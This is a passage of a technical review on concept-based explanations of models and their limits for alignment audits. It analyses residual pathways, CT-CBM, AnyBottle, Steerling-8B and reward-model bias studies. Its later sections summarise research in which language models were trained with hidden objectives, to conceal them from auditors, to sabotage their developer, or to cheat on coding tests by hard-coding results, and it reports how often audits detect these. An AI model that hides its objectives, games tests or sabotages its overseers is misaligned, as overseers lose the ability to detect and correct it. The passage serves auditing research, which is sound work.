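The pathway makes little difference with the full lists but a large one with the reduced lists, for different reasons in the two datasets. With nine animal concepts, Res-SCBM is 15.6 points more accurate than a linear classifier given their true values, so its pathway must supply information that such a classifier can't get from the nine. With 22 bird concepts, the true values alone would give 84.9% accuracy, far more than any of the models achieved. Much of the bottlenecks' shortfall there comes from predicting the listed concepts badly, and the pathway may partly compensate for those mistakes.

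With all 22 bird concepts corrected, Res-SCBM's accuracy rose above 90%, close to that of the concept embedding model. With only a few corrected, Res-SCBM was more accurate than that model. Its training included Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty for mistakes made when every concept is corrected, which proved essential for large pathways. With 20 pathway units, the model responded to corrections even without the penalty. With 500 units and no penalty, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy, although the concept scores were about as accurate as before. The model updates the pathway with or without the penalty, so updating alone didn't keep predictions dependent on the concepts.

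Marcou and colleagues give a possible reason why an update may do little. The formula uses only the covariance predicted for each photograph. That covariance can stay near zero even when a concept and a pathway unit rise and fall together across photographs because their predicted means do. The pathway could therefore duplicate a concept and still not change when someone corrects that concept.

All four benchmarks consist of images, and the method would be hard to apply unchanged to a large text vocabulary. The covariance matrix grows with the square of the total number of concepts and pathway units. With 22 concepts and 20 units, it has 1,764 entries. With the 33,732 concepts in Steerling-8B, it would have more than a billion, and the model would have to predict a new matrix for every input.

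## How do text models find and name the concepts that are missing?

A residual pathway collects information that the vocabulary lacks, so it is a natural place to look for missing concepts. Several methods repeatedly find something the current list fails to explain, propose a concept for it, add the concept and refit the model. This can correct misattribution, as adding length does for the response scorer, but the search has to propose length itself rather than something correlated with it.

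Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, run the loop on image classifiers. They use a model that places images and words in the same space, so every word has a direction. They first train some unnamed directions to improve on the named concepts' predictions, then replace these with named ones, one at a time, until none remain. Each replacement starts near the average of the named directions, and they train it to be accurate and to resemble entries in a bank of candidate nouns and adjectives. A direction can end up between several candidates, and if the missing concept isn't in the bank, the direction can only get the name of a similar concept.

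In 2023, Ludan and colleagues proposed using a language model to suggest concepts for text models. Their system gives GPT-4 examples that a linear layer has misclassified and prompts it for a concept that would help. This finds concepts that are missing for predicting the label, but an auditor may need the ones missing for explaining a predictor's output. Suppose a predictor gives misspelled reviews lower ratings, and a bottleneck that ignores spelling rates those reviews correctly. Those reviews are not among the bottleneck's mistakes, so the examples give GPT-4 no evidence that spelling is missing.

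### Building a bank of topics

Ludan's system also needs GPT-4 to score the concepts in every new text, which is expensive. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, a method that avoids this and turns a trained text classifier into a concept bottleneck model. The only language model it needs to find concepts is Gemma-2-9B, which is fairly small.

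Gemma processes each training text once and lists its main topics in a few words. A clustering algorithm groups topics with similar meanings, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature". Gemma then receives the 15 topics nearest the centre of each cluster and generates a label for what they have in common, in this case "supernatural entities". The amount of computation grows with the number of texts, whereas in the method of Tan and colleagues it grows with the number of texts times the number of concepts.

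The prompt asks for topics, so the bank will mostly contain topics. Gemma is unlikely to list "long", "polite" or "full of spelling mistakes" as the subject of a text. If a classifier relies on one of these properties, the loop can add only topics that correlate with it.

The published version of CT-CBM gives each candidate two scores and multiplies them:

- Importance measures how much the original classifier uses the concept. The concept's direction is the arrow from the average activations of texts without it to the average activations of texts with it. Another method, integrated gradients, estimates how much each activation contributes to the score of the correct class. The importance is the size of the overlap between the two, averaged over the training texts.
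- Identifiability measures how well the direction detects the concept. A simple rule marks a concept as present if a text lies further along its direction than the median text, and the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, measures how often the rule is right.

The second score disadvantages rare concepts, because the rule marks about half of all texts as containing the concept, however rare it is. If a concept occurs in 1% of texts, even a perfect direction gets an F1 score of at most 2 × 1 / (50 + 1), or 0.04. For a concept in 30% of texts, the maximum is 2 × 30 / (50 + 30), or 0.75. A property that completely determines a few predictions, like the food blogger in the earlier example, would rank low even if the bank included it.

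Bhan and colleagues start with a small set of high-scoring concepts that covers at least 99% of the training texts. To avoid near-duplicates, they group concepts that tend to occur in the same texts and draw from different groups. Each later round adds one concept per group. The scores stay the same throughout, so they never look for the texts that the current list fails to explain. The residual layer affects when they stop adding concepts, but not which concepts they add.

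### When to stop

In each round, CT-CBM trains a layer that predicts the concepts from the classifier's frozen activations. It also trains a linear layer that predicts the class from the concept scores, and a residual layer that goes straight from the activations to the class. When the concept list seems complete, the method removes the residual layer, and the final model uses only concept scores.

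The preprint and the published paper judge completeness differently. Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, the first preprint, use the residual layer's share of the decision. For one text and one class, this is

share = |r| / (|r| + |a₁c₁| + |a₂c₂| + …)

where r is the residual layer's contribution to the class score and aᵢcᵢ is the contribution of concept i, its weight times its score. They average the share over all texts and classes, and stop when its moving average over four rounds no longer falls. They then keep the round with the lowest share.

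A falling share is weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula adds up the concepts' contributions without their signs, so contributions that cancel still count. If two concepts contribute +3 and −3 and the residual layer contributes +2, the residual layer's share is 2 / (2 + 6), or 25%, even though the whole net score of 2 comes from that layer. The rule also requires only that the share has levelled off, which can happen while it is still large.

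In the published paper, the procedure instead stops when the model without the residual layer is at least 95% as accurate as the model with it. This criterion is easier to interpret, but it is loose when the task is easy. If the model with the layer were 99.5% accurate, the model without it could pass at 94.5%, with eleven times as many errors.

The two papers also make different claims about leakage. In the preprint's abstract, Bhan and colleagues say that the residual connection addresses leakage. The idea is that unnamed information can go through the residual layer instead of being encoded in the concept scores. They kept this claim in the abstract of a May 2025 revision, but the abstract published in November doesn't mention the residual connection. The published paper's table comparing CT-CBM with other methods also no longer includes leakage, though the text still says that the layer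 reduces it.

Dropping the claim from the abstract was sensible, because neither paper measures leakage and the final model has no residual layer to absorb it. Some results suggest that leakage remains. With CT-CBM's own topics, the published model classifies AG News articles with 91.1% accuracy, but its F1 score for detecting the concepts is only 52 out of 100. Concept scores this inaccurate probably predict the class so well only because they contain other information. The F1 score could also be lower because Gemma may not list every topic present in a text.

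### Accuracy with a dozen concepts

The preprint tests CT-CBM on four datasets: news articles (AG News), encyclopedia entries (DBpedia), medical abstracts and film synopses. The published paper adds Ledgar, a collection of contract clauses. These are the results for a BERT classifier, with the number of concepts in brackets. "Other topics" means CT-CBM chose from concepts generated with Tan and colleagues' method.

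| Dataset | Original BERT | Preprint, own topics | Preprint, other topics | Published, other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% (11) | 91.1% (12) | 90.6% (12) |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.3% (10) | 99.4% (16) | 99.5% (18) |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7% | 57.5% (13) | 59.2% (10) | 56.7% (15) |
| Film genres | 91.7% | 90.6% (11) | 91.4% (12) | 92.7% (14) |
| Ledgar | 95.6% | – | – | 96.1% (13) |

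The competing methods in the published paper used between 41 and 78 concepts to reach similar accuracy. A list of 12 concepts is far easier to read, and small lists allow fewer of the meaningless combinations described earlier.

The published model is 56.7% accurate on the medical abstracts, six points below BERT, yet it met the 95% stopping rule. The rule missed part of this loss because it compared the concepts with the version that has the residual layer, which was also less accurate than BERT. If the test data resemble the data used for stopping, that version was at most 56.7 / 0.95, or 59.7%, accurate.

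All of these comparisons use the true label as the target. The final bottleneck is a new classifier built on BERT's activations, and Bhan and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with the original BERT. The results are encouraging for someone who wants to replace BERT with a readable model, but they don't tell someone auditing BERT whether the 12 concepts account for its mistakes.

### Complete lists and good substitutes

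A small residual share is compatible with a large error in the weights. For the response scorer, suppose that politeness is the only named concept and gets as much of the credit as it can, and that politeness and length are jointly normal. The preprint's formula then gives these average shares for the pathway:

| Correlation between politeness and length | Pathway's average share | Error in politeness's weight |
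|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 34% | 0.9 |

The residual pathway's share is smallest when the weight is furthest from its true value. The published rule has the same weakness. If the scorer labels responses "good" when their score is above average, politeness alone predicts 96% of the labels correctly at a correlation of 0.99. Politeness therefore passes the 95% test as a complete vocabulary, even though its weight is almost six times the true value.

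An experiment in the published paper suggests that substitutes are common in practice. Bhan and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random numbers, repeated the procedure ten times and compared the averages with the normal method:

| Dataset | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, random | Concepts, normal | Concepts, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6% | 90.5% | 12 | 13.5 |
| DBpedia | 99.5% | 99.5% | 18 | 18.9 |
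| Film genres | 92.7% | 91.7% | 14 | 14.1 |

The normal method chose concepts that the model could detect more accurately, especially on DBpedia, where the F1 score was 93 instead of 79. But lists chosen without considering what BERT uses were nearly as accurate and hardly longer. If many lists pass the test, passing it is little evidence that a list contains the concepts BERT relies on.

In one of the paper's examples, changing "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in a news article switched the prediction from business to technology. The article's concept changed from "Financial terms" to "Security and identification methods", though neither version seems to be about identification methods. The second concept probably represents technology in general. A reader can guess that in this example because the change in topic is obvious.

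### Looking where the model and its explanation disagree

*AnyBottle*, described earlier for images, chooses each new concept based on what the current list fails to explain. Its candidate concepts start as unnamed patterns, which are the many thousands of units in a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rebuild another model's activations from a few active units at a time.

The predictor under study is a black box that works from the same activations. Each round has four steps:

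1. A least-squares fit predicts the black box's outputs from the concepts chosen so far. The difference is the unexplained part.
2. The method takes the texts with the largest unexplained part and finds the words that matter to the black box but not to the current bottleneck.
3. It collects candidates that are active on those words in enough of the texts.
4. It adds the candidate whose activity best matches the unexplained part across the whole dataset, then retrains the bottleneck.

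The target in the first step is the black-box predictor's output, so this loop can find a shortcut that makes its predictions wrong. If the predictor gives lower scores to misspelled reviews, those reviews have a large unexplained part, and the misspelled words are where the predictor and the bottleneck differ. The paper lists copying a black box's shortcuts as a limitation, but it is an advantage for an audit.

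However, the search works less well when an included concept stands in for a missing one. The better politeness stands in for length, for example, the less of length's effect remains in the unexplained part, and the more easily another candidate can outrank length.

The paper tests the method on two text datasets, AG News and PubMed-20k, where the task is to identify the role of each sentence in a medical abstract. One kind of black box was a small network trained for the task. The other was a language model that answered from a prompt without any training on the task. Accuracy here is the average over classes:

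| Dataset and black box | Black box | Bottleneck | Concepts | Name score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, trained | 90.5% | 90.4% | 94 | 0.47 |
| AG News, prompted | 69.7% | 70.5% | 30 | 0.09 |
| PubMed-20k, trained | 76.1% | 76.0% | 100 | 0.53 |
| PubMed-20k, prompted | 27.9% | 43.8% | 23 | 0.15 |

About 100 concepts were enough to match the accuracy of the trained black boxes. A linear classifier on the same pool used over 25,000 units, but did no better on AG News and was 2.5 points worse on PubMed-20k.

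In the last row, the bottleneck is 16 points more accurate than the black box it is supposed to explain, so the two must often disagree. This is because *AnyBottle* uses the black box's outputs to choose concepts but trains the final bottleneck on the true labels. An auditor could keep the same concepts and train the final bottleneck on the black box's outputs instead.

The last column measures how well the names predict when concepts are active. One language model reads the documents in which a concept is most active and describes what they share. A second model uses only this description to predict how active the concept will be in other documents. The score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activity. The best score, 0.53, means that the description accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the concept's activity. For the prompted black boxes, the names have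 almost no predictive value.

The pool limits this method, just as the candidate bank limits CT-CBM. If no unit responds to a property, the loop can't add that property, even if the black box uses it. Madsen and colleagues object to sparse autoencoders in general, citing work in which different random starting points gave different sets of features. They work for Guide Labs, which sells an alternative, but their objection is relevant to how far to trust a list drawn from a single pool.

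### A vocabulary of 33,000 concepts

The alternative is Steerling-8B, the language model discussed earlier. Guide Labs made the vocabulary before training the model, so the names came first.

A language model generated about 500 million tags for short passages from 6.6 million documents. Clustering and filtering reduced the tags to over 33,000 concepts, which a smaller model then used to label the 1.5 trillion tokens of training text. Unlike CT-CBM's prompt, the prompts used here also covered purpose and tone, so the vocabulary isn't limited to topics.

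Madsen and colleagues showed people the words typical of a concept and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how well various names fitted those words. Names in the vocabulary averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is good evidence that the names describe groups of texts that people recognise, but it doesn't test whether the trained model uses each concept in the sense of its name.

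A list of 33,000 concepts is still incomplete, so the model also learns about 101,000 unknown concepts with no labels. Just before the output layer, it splits its activations into three parts:

activations = named part + unknown part + residual

The named part is the sum of one learned direction per named concept, each multiplied by how strongly that concept is present. The unknown part is the same kind of sum for the unknown concepts. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score splits into the same parts.

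Four losses train the model:

- The language-modelling loss hides some of the tokens and rewards the model for predicting them.
- The concept loss compares the named concepts with the labels. A label covers a whole passage, so the model first calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 at two tokens, this is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever remains of the activations after subtracting the labelled concepts.
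- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named part and the unknown part.

Early in training, the model mostly uses the correct concept labels instead of its own predictions, and it relies on its predictions more as they improve. This is meant to limit leakage. Training also switches off the residual at random so that the model depends on it less.

The independence loss removes overlap between the named concepts and the unknown part, which moves credit to the named concept whether or not it belongs there. In the response scorer, as with the residual pathways discussed earlier, keeping the unknown part uncorrelated with politeness raises politeness's weight from 0.2 to 0.8. This is a counterexample to Madsen and colleagues' argument that the loss targets exactly what attribution needs because overlap would inflate one part and reduce the other.

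### What an exact sum establishes

The three parts always add up exactly because the residual is defined as whatever the other two leave over. This would be true even if the concepts were meaningless.

Suppose the score for a token is 10, with 4 from the named part, 5 from the unknown part and 1 from the residual. If we replace the named directions with random ones that contribute 7, the residual becomes −2 and the total is still 10. Exactness therefore rules out arithmetic error in the explanation, but it doesn't show that the division into concepts is right.

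Guide Labs measures the division with "concept contribution", the combined size of the named and unknown contributions as a share of the total size of all three. In the example it is (4 + 5) / 10, or 90%. With the random directions it is (7 + 5) / (7 + 5 + 2), or 86%, which would still look like a good result. Unlike with random directions, training encourages the real model to use its directions, but concept contribution alone can't confirm that the model uses them.

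For Steerling-8B, concept contribution averages 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The 87.6% includes both named and unknown concepts, and a person can read only the named ones. A separate figure for the named concepts could still mislead, because it would measure contributions to token scores, while the model's choice depends on the differences between those scores. A concept that added 4 to every token's score would have a large contribution but no effect on the prediction.

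The residual can also matter more than a small share implies. When Guide Labs removed it in the experiment mentioned earlier, the model lost nearly half its advantage over chance on HellaSwag.

An exact sum can predict the effects of some interventions. If someone changes one concept's strength at this last step and keeps everything else fixed, including the residual, the scores change by exactly the amount the explanation gives. Recalculating the residual would cancel the change. To steer the model, however, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction to the activations in earlier layers as well. Later layers then process the changed activations, which has effects that the list of contributions doesn't predict.

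Basu and colleagues, who don't work for Guide Labs, found that a concept's name poorly predicted the effect of changing that concept. The sum could still be exact for every answer in their medical test.

Madsen and colleagues distinguish between measuring a concept's contribution correctly and naming the concept correctly. In their example, a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation gives the right number for the concept's effect, but part of that effect comes from gender.

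### Does a larger model rely more on its concepts?

Guide Labs trained models using amounts of computing power that spanned three orders of magnitude. With more computing power, concept contribution rose, the models detected labelled concepts better, the named and unknown parts correlated less, and the tokens that a concept promotes matched its name better. Adding the concepts only slightly changed how prediction quality improved with scale. The finished model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

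The parts added to make concepts readable account for about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling-8B, which suggests that readable concepts can remain practical in large models.

The evidence that larger models are also easier to understand is weaker. Extrapolating from the small models gave a concept contribution of 91.5% for Steerling-8B, about four points too high, and the fitted curve explains only half of the variation between models. A rise in the combined share of named and unknown concepts could also come entirely from the unknown ones, which the reconstruction loss trains to capture what the named ones miss.

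Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002, which measures how well it detects concepts, is also hard to interpret because it is an average over 33,000 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. If a typical passage contained ten concepts, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability of 0.03% would have a loss of about 0.003.

### Naming the unknown concepts

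An unknown concept begins as a direction with no description. To name it, an analyst can read the texts in which it is most active, as in *AnyBottle*, or look at how it affects the output. The second method is easy in Steerling-8B, because multiplying the concept's direction by the output layer's weights gives its effect on the score of every token. If the concept most raises the scores of "unfortunately", "sorry" and "regret", the analyst might call it "apology".

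Guide Labs uses such lists of tokens to check the concepts that already have names. A language model rates how well each list matches the name, and the average rating for Steerling-8B is 3.77 out of 5. The same lists could supply first guesses at names for the unknown concepts.

A description of when a concept is active may differ from a description of its effect. A concept might be active in complaints about late deliveries and promote apologetic words. Naming it only "late delivery" or only "apology" would leave out the connection between the two. For some concepts, both descriptions are hard to find. A direction that responds to the length of a response may be active in texts on every subject and promote no distinctive words, so a reader who isn't already thinking about length could easily leave it unnamed.

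## What can an incomplete vocabulary reveal about an objective nobody anticipated?

An alignment audit looks for objectives or habits that a model's developers didn't intend. If the auditor uses a concept explanation, its vocabulary will include only objectives that somebody has thought of. An unlisted objective can show up as extra weight on a harmless concept, as output that the explanation can't account for, or not at all.

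Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted 14 hidden behaviours in language models, and some of them illustrate these cases. One is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. If most of the test questions concern sanctions and the vocabulary includes "cautious about escalation", the explanation could attribute most of the behaviour to that concept, and the model would only look cautious. Another is a tendency to become much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. If no named concept varies with conversation length, this behaviour stays in the unexplained part. A third is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, while treating everyone else normally. If no test user claims to work there, the behaviour never appears, and the explanation looks exactly like that of a model without it.

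A clean result therefore shows only that the explanation gave no appreciable weight to the listed objectives on the inputs tested. The model may still use those objectives, because an unlisted objective can hide a listed one, as length could hide politeness in the response scorer.

To conclude more, an auditor needs to know how often audits find an objective when one is present. Researchers estimate this by planting objectives in models and asking other people, or AI agents, to find them.

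### A model trained to hide its objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue high reward scores for their own sake, then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective identified it. That is encouraging, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%.

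People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes AI agents that can replay it from the beginning. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools solved the game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be higher than they would be on other models.

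The most useful tools were interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data. Neither requires a list of objectives, although the search needs a query. In one example, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, which few auditors would have thought to list. Further tests confirmed the suspicion.

Anthropic also built an agent that writes tests for a behaviour once a researcher has named it. In 88% of runs, its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The gap between 88% and 13% suggests that working out what to test for is much harder than testing for it, although the tasks and models differ, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the value of naming the behaviour. Another agent holds hundreds of conversations looking for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person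 had to review many transcripts to pick them out.

### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the behaviour.

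| Tool added to ordinary chat | What someone has to choose beforehand | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing the openings | Nothing about the behaviour | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a second model supplying prompts | Nothing about the behaviour | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answers for it, with a second model supplying the starts | Nothing about the behaviour | 51.6% |
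| None | Nothing about the behaviour | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 106 scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | The concept of honesty | 22.3% |

The Petri results show that a fixed list can both help and hinder an investigation. Most of Petri's scenarios offer opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it had only ordinary chat. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 with only chat. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as agents without them, and half of them asked about ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised.

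The ranking also reflects how the models learned the behaviours. Text completion found the behaviour in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents, probably because completing a document resembles how those models learned about themselves. On models trained on conversations, with the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how an objective would arise by accident.

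Sparse autoencoders, which don't require a list of behaviours either, helped little overall, but they did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent recognised this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose active features included AI governance and criticism of government. For a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder picked out features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

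An investigator's vocabulary can also be incomplete. Petri's summaries of the increasingly enthusiastic model described its escalating enthusiasm directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a familiar concept that resembled it.

### How much a clean audit should change our minds

Suppose an auditor initially believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the audit would detect it with probability d and never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean result is

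0.1 × (1 − d) / (1 − 0.1 × d)

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 58.0% (best tool) | 4.5% |
| 35.5% (ordinary chat) | 6.7% |
| 22.2% (hardest models, average over tools) | 8.0% |
| 0% | 10% |

The benchmark's detection rates are a generous estimate of how often an auditor would identify an unanticipated objective, because the agent gets ten guesses and someone who knows the answer checks them. A real auditor with ten hypotheses would still have to work out which one, if any, is right. But a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do better.

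Repeating the audit may help less than it seems. If each audit independently has an even chance of finding any given objective, two clean audits reduce the 10% to 2.7%. But if the audit always finds the same half of all objectives and never finds the rest, the first clean audit reduces the 10% to 5.3% and the second adds nothing. Real audits seem to lie between these cases, since audits using ordinary chat found some behaviours in nearly every run and others only rarely.

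Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit process that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company, without flagging two harmless ones. Three successes out of three show only, with 95% confidence, that the detection rate is above 37%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide, and sabotage would be near the top of most lists of worrying objectives. Treutlein and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to whether current Claude models are overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

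### Lists of biases

Researchers can also test fixed lists on reward models and language models that judge answers, because they have catalogued these models' biases for years. Commonly listed biases include length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user.

A good list of attributes can help reduce bias in reward models. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains internal dimensions to represent listed attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it estimates which attributes most affect a reward model's scores and adjusts the model's final weights to reduce their influence. Across five reward models, this raised accuracy on three tests of bias by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points.

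The adjustment follows the direction in which the model's activations vary together with the listed attribute, so it can also pick up whatever correlates with that attribute. Take the response scorer, 0.2 × politeness + 1.0 × length, with a correlation of 0.6 and no other activations. A full-strength edit aimed at politeness turns it into

−0.39 × politeness + 0.65 × length

The scorer now penalises politeness and still rewards length. A test on the same responses would suggest that the bias is gone, because the new scores have no correlation with politeness. Liu and colleagues limit each edit by its effect on accuracy and use controlled rewrites to define the attributes, which should reduce this problem. But they estimate the direction of the edit from ordinary responses, where attributes remain correlated.

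Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, start with seven known biases and search for others. Their method repeats these steps up to four times:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites wrong answers so that they appeal to a known bias.
2. The judge under study chooses between each rewritten answer and a correct one. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its choice and then explain that explanation further.
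3. The teacher reads the explanations, proposes new biases and merges duplicates.
4. The teacher adds each proposed bias to the wrong answers in a separate test set. If the judge makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list.

The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges. They include a preference for new or unusual information, and a preference for answers that match the source word for word. These are the results for five of the judges:

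| Judge | Biases found | Original error rate | Average error rate with a bias added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 43.4% | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The counts probably include some false discoveries. A candidate bias passes if it increases the judge's errors at all, so about half would pass even if rewriting the answers only changed the verdicts at random. The judge with the most biases was already close to the 50% error rate of random guessing. The last column also averages only over biases that passed, so it had to be higher than the original error rate. Chance is a less plausible explanation for average increases of 10 points or more, as in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lai and colleagues also checked that longer answers or accidental changes to the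 answers didn't cause the effect. Even if some of the 48 biases are false discoveries, seven was clearly too few.

The search relies on the judge's mistakes, so it can miss a bias that usually favours the right answer in the data it starts from. The method can also test only biases that the teacher can describe in words.

### When the correction moves the problem

Even a correctly identified bias is hard to remove in isolation. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model to produce responses that a reward model scored highly, and subtracted a penalty for length. They repeated the training four times for each penalty:

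| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones by that confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate. The drop in accuracy didn't extend to multiple-choice questions. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models, which already tend to favour confident responses. Accuracy might also have fallen because a shorter response leaves less room to work out the answer. Someone who checked only length would have considered the penalty a success.

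An auditor who relies on a misleading explanation can cause a similar problem. Suppose the explanation of the response scorer gives politeness a weight of 0.8, and the auditor subtracts 0.8 × politeness to remove the bias. The corrected score is length − 0.6 × politeness, which is uncorrelated with politeness in the audit data.

A developer then trains a chatbot on this corrected score, with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. If politeness and length in the chatbot's initial responses are jointly normal, with standard deviations of 1 and correlation ρ, training changes average politeness in proportion to ρ − 0.6 and average length in proportion to 1 − 0.6ρ.

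| Correlation in the chatbot's initial responses | Relative change in politeness | Relative change in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | +0.64 |
| 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.46 |

Training can make the chatbot ruder, more polite or neither, although the auditor's data and the corrected scorer are the same in every row, so no statistic from the audit data can distinguish these cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing cases in which a correction succeeds, shifts the problem to another bias, or lowers true quality, while every score computed from the audit data stays the same. This holds even if the auditor can see the true quality of each response in those data.

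Their remedy is to compare a model's responses after training on the original score with its responses after training on the corrected one. None of the 30 published works they surveyed had measured everything this requires. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, two of them in Lamparth and colleagues' new tests. Another twelve measured an improvement after optimisation but didn't track the other biases needed to rule out substitution, and the remaining thirteen had no such measurement of quality.

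Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, but they acknowledge that passing such a test rules out substitution only among the biases it measures.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

Sparse autoencoders learn features from a model's activations, so nobody has to choose a list of concepts first. But they don't reconstruct the activations exactly, and an objective could depend on the part they leave out.

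This remainder can matter greatly for behaviour. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate was informal and applied to the autoencoders of the time. Expressing lost accuracy as computing power also makes the damage look larger than the usual measures do.

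The remainder is partly predictable. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined autoencoders for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear function that predicts the reconstruction error from the original activations. It explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A similar fit explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's size.

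The linearly predictable part probably includes features that the autoencoder hasn't learned yet. The unpredictable part seems to contain fewer of them, since an autoencoder trained on it reconstructed it less well and learned features that were harder to interpret. It still worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. In the middle layers, at a given level of sparsity, its share of the activations stayed about constant as the autoencoders grew. Larger autoencoders also tended to reconstruct the same tokens poorly as smaller ones did. If this pattern continues, an auditor can't expect to eliminate the unpredictable part by training ever larger autoencoders.

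Training autoencoders on a single subject helps to some extent. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), autoencoders trained only on clinical text left less of it unexplained than general-purpose ones did, but a larger share of the remainder was non-linear. An auditor would also have to know which subject to choose, which is difficult when the objective is unknown.

A small remainder doesn't guarantee that the features are right either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a test by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Two kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the learned features. The survey also describes work by Karvonen and colleagues on a model trained on chess moves. Rules built from the best autoencoder's features reconstructed the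 board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.98 for linear classifiers trained to detect each property. Training those classifiers required choosing the properties in advance, which an auditor can't do for an objective nobody anticipated.

Some methods add the remainder back so that the explanation reproduces the model exactly, much as Steerling-8B does with its residual. In a study of subject-verb agreement that the survey discusses, Marks and colleagues found that removing these remainders, or error terms, from the main stream of activations severely disrupted the model, so the readable features depended on a part that nobody had interpreted. A list of readable features is therefore no evidence against an objective in the remainder, though these findings aren't evidence that any model has one there.

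### From complete accounts to useful ones

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a model's mechanisms completely by breaking it into readable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team now gives priority to safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. The team also changed its priorities because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and because recent misbehaviour by AI agents has created an urgent need for investigations. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

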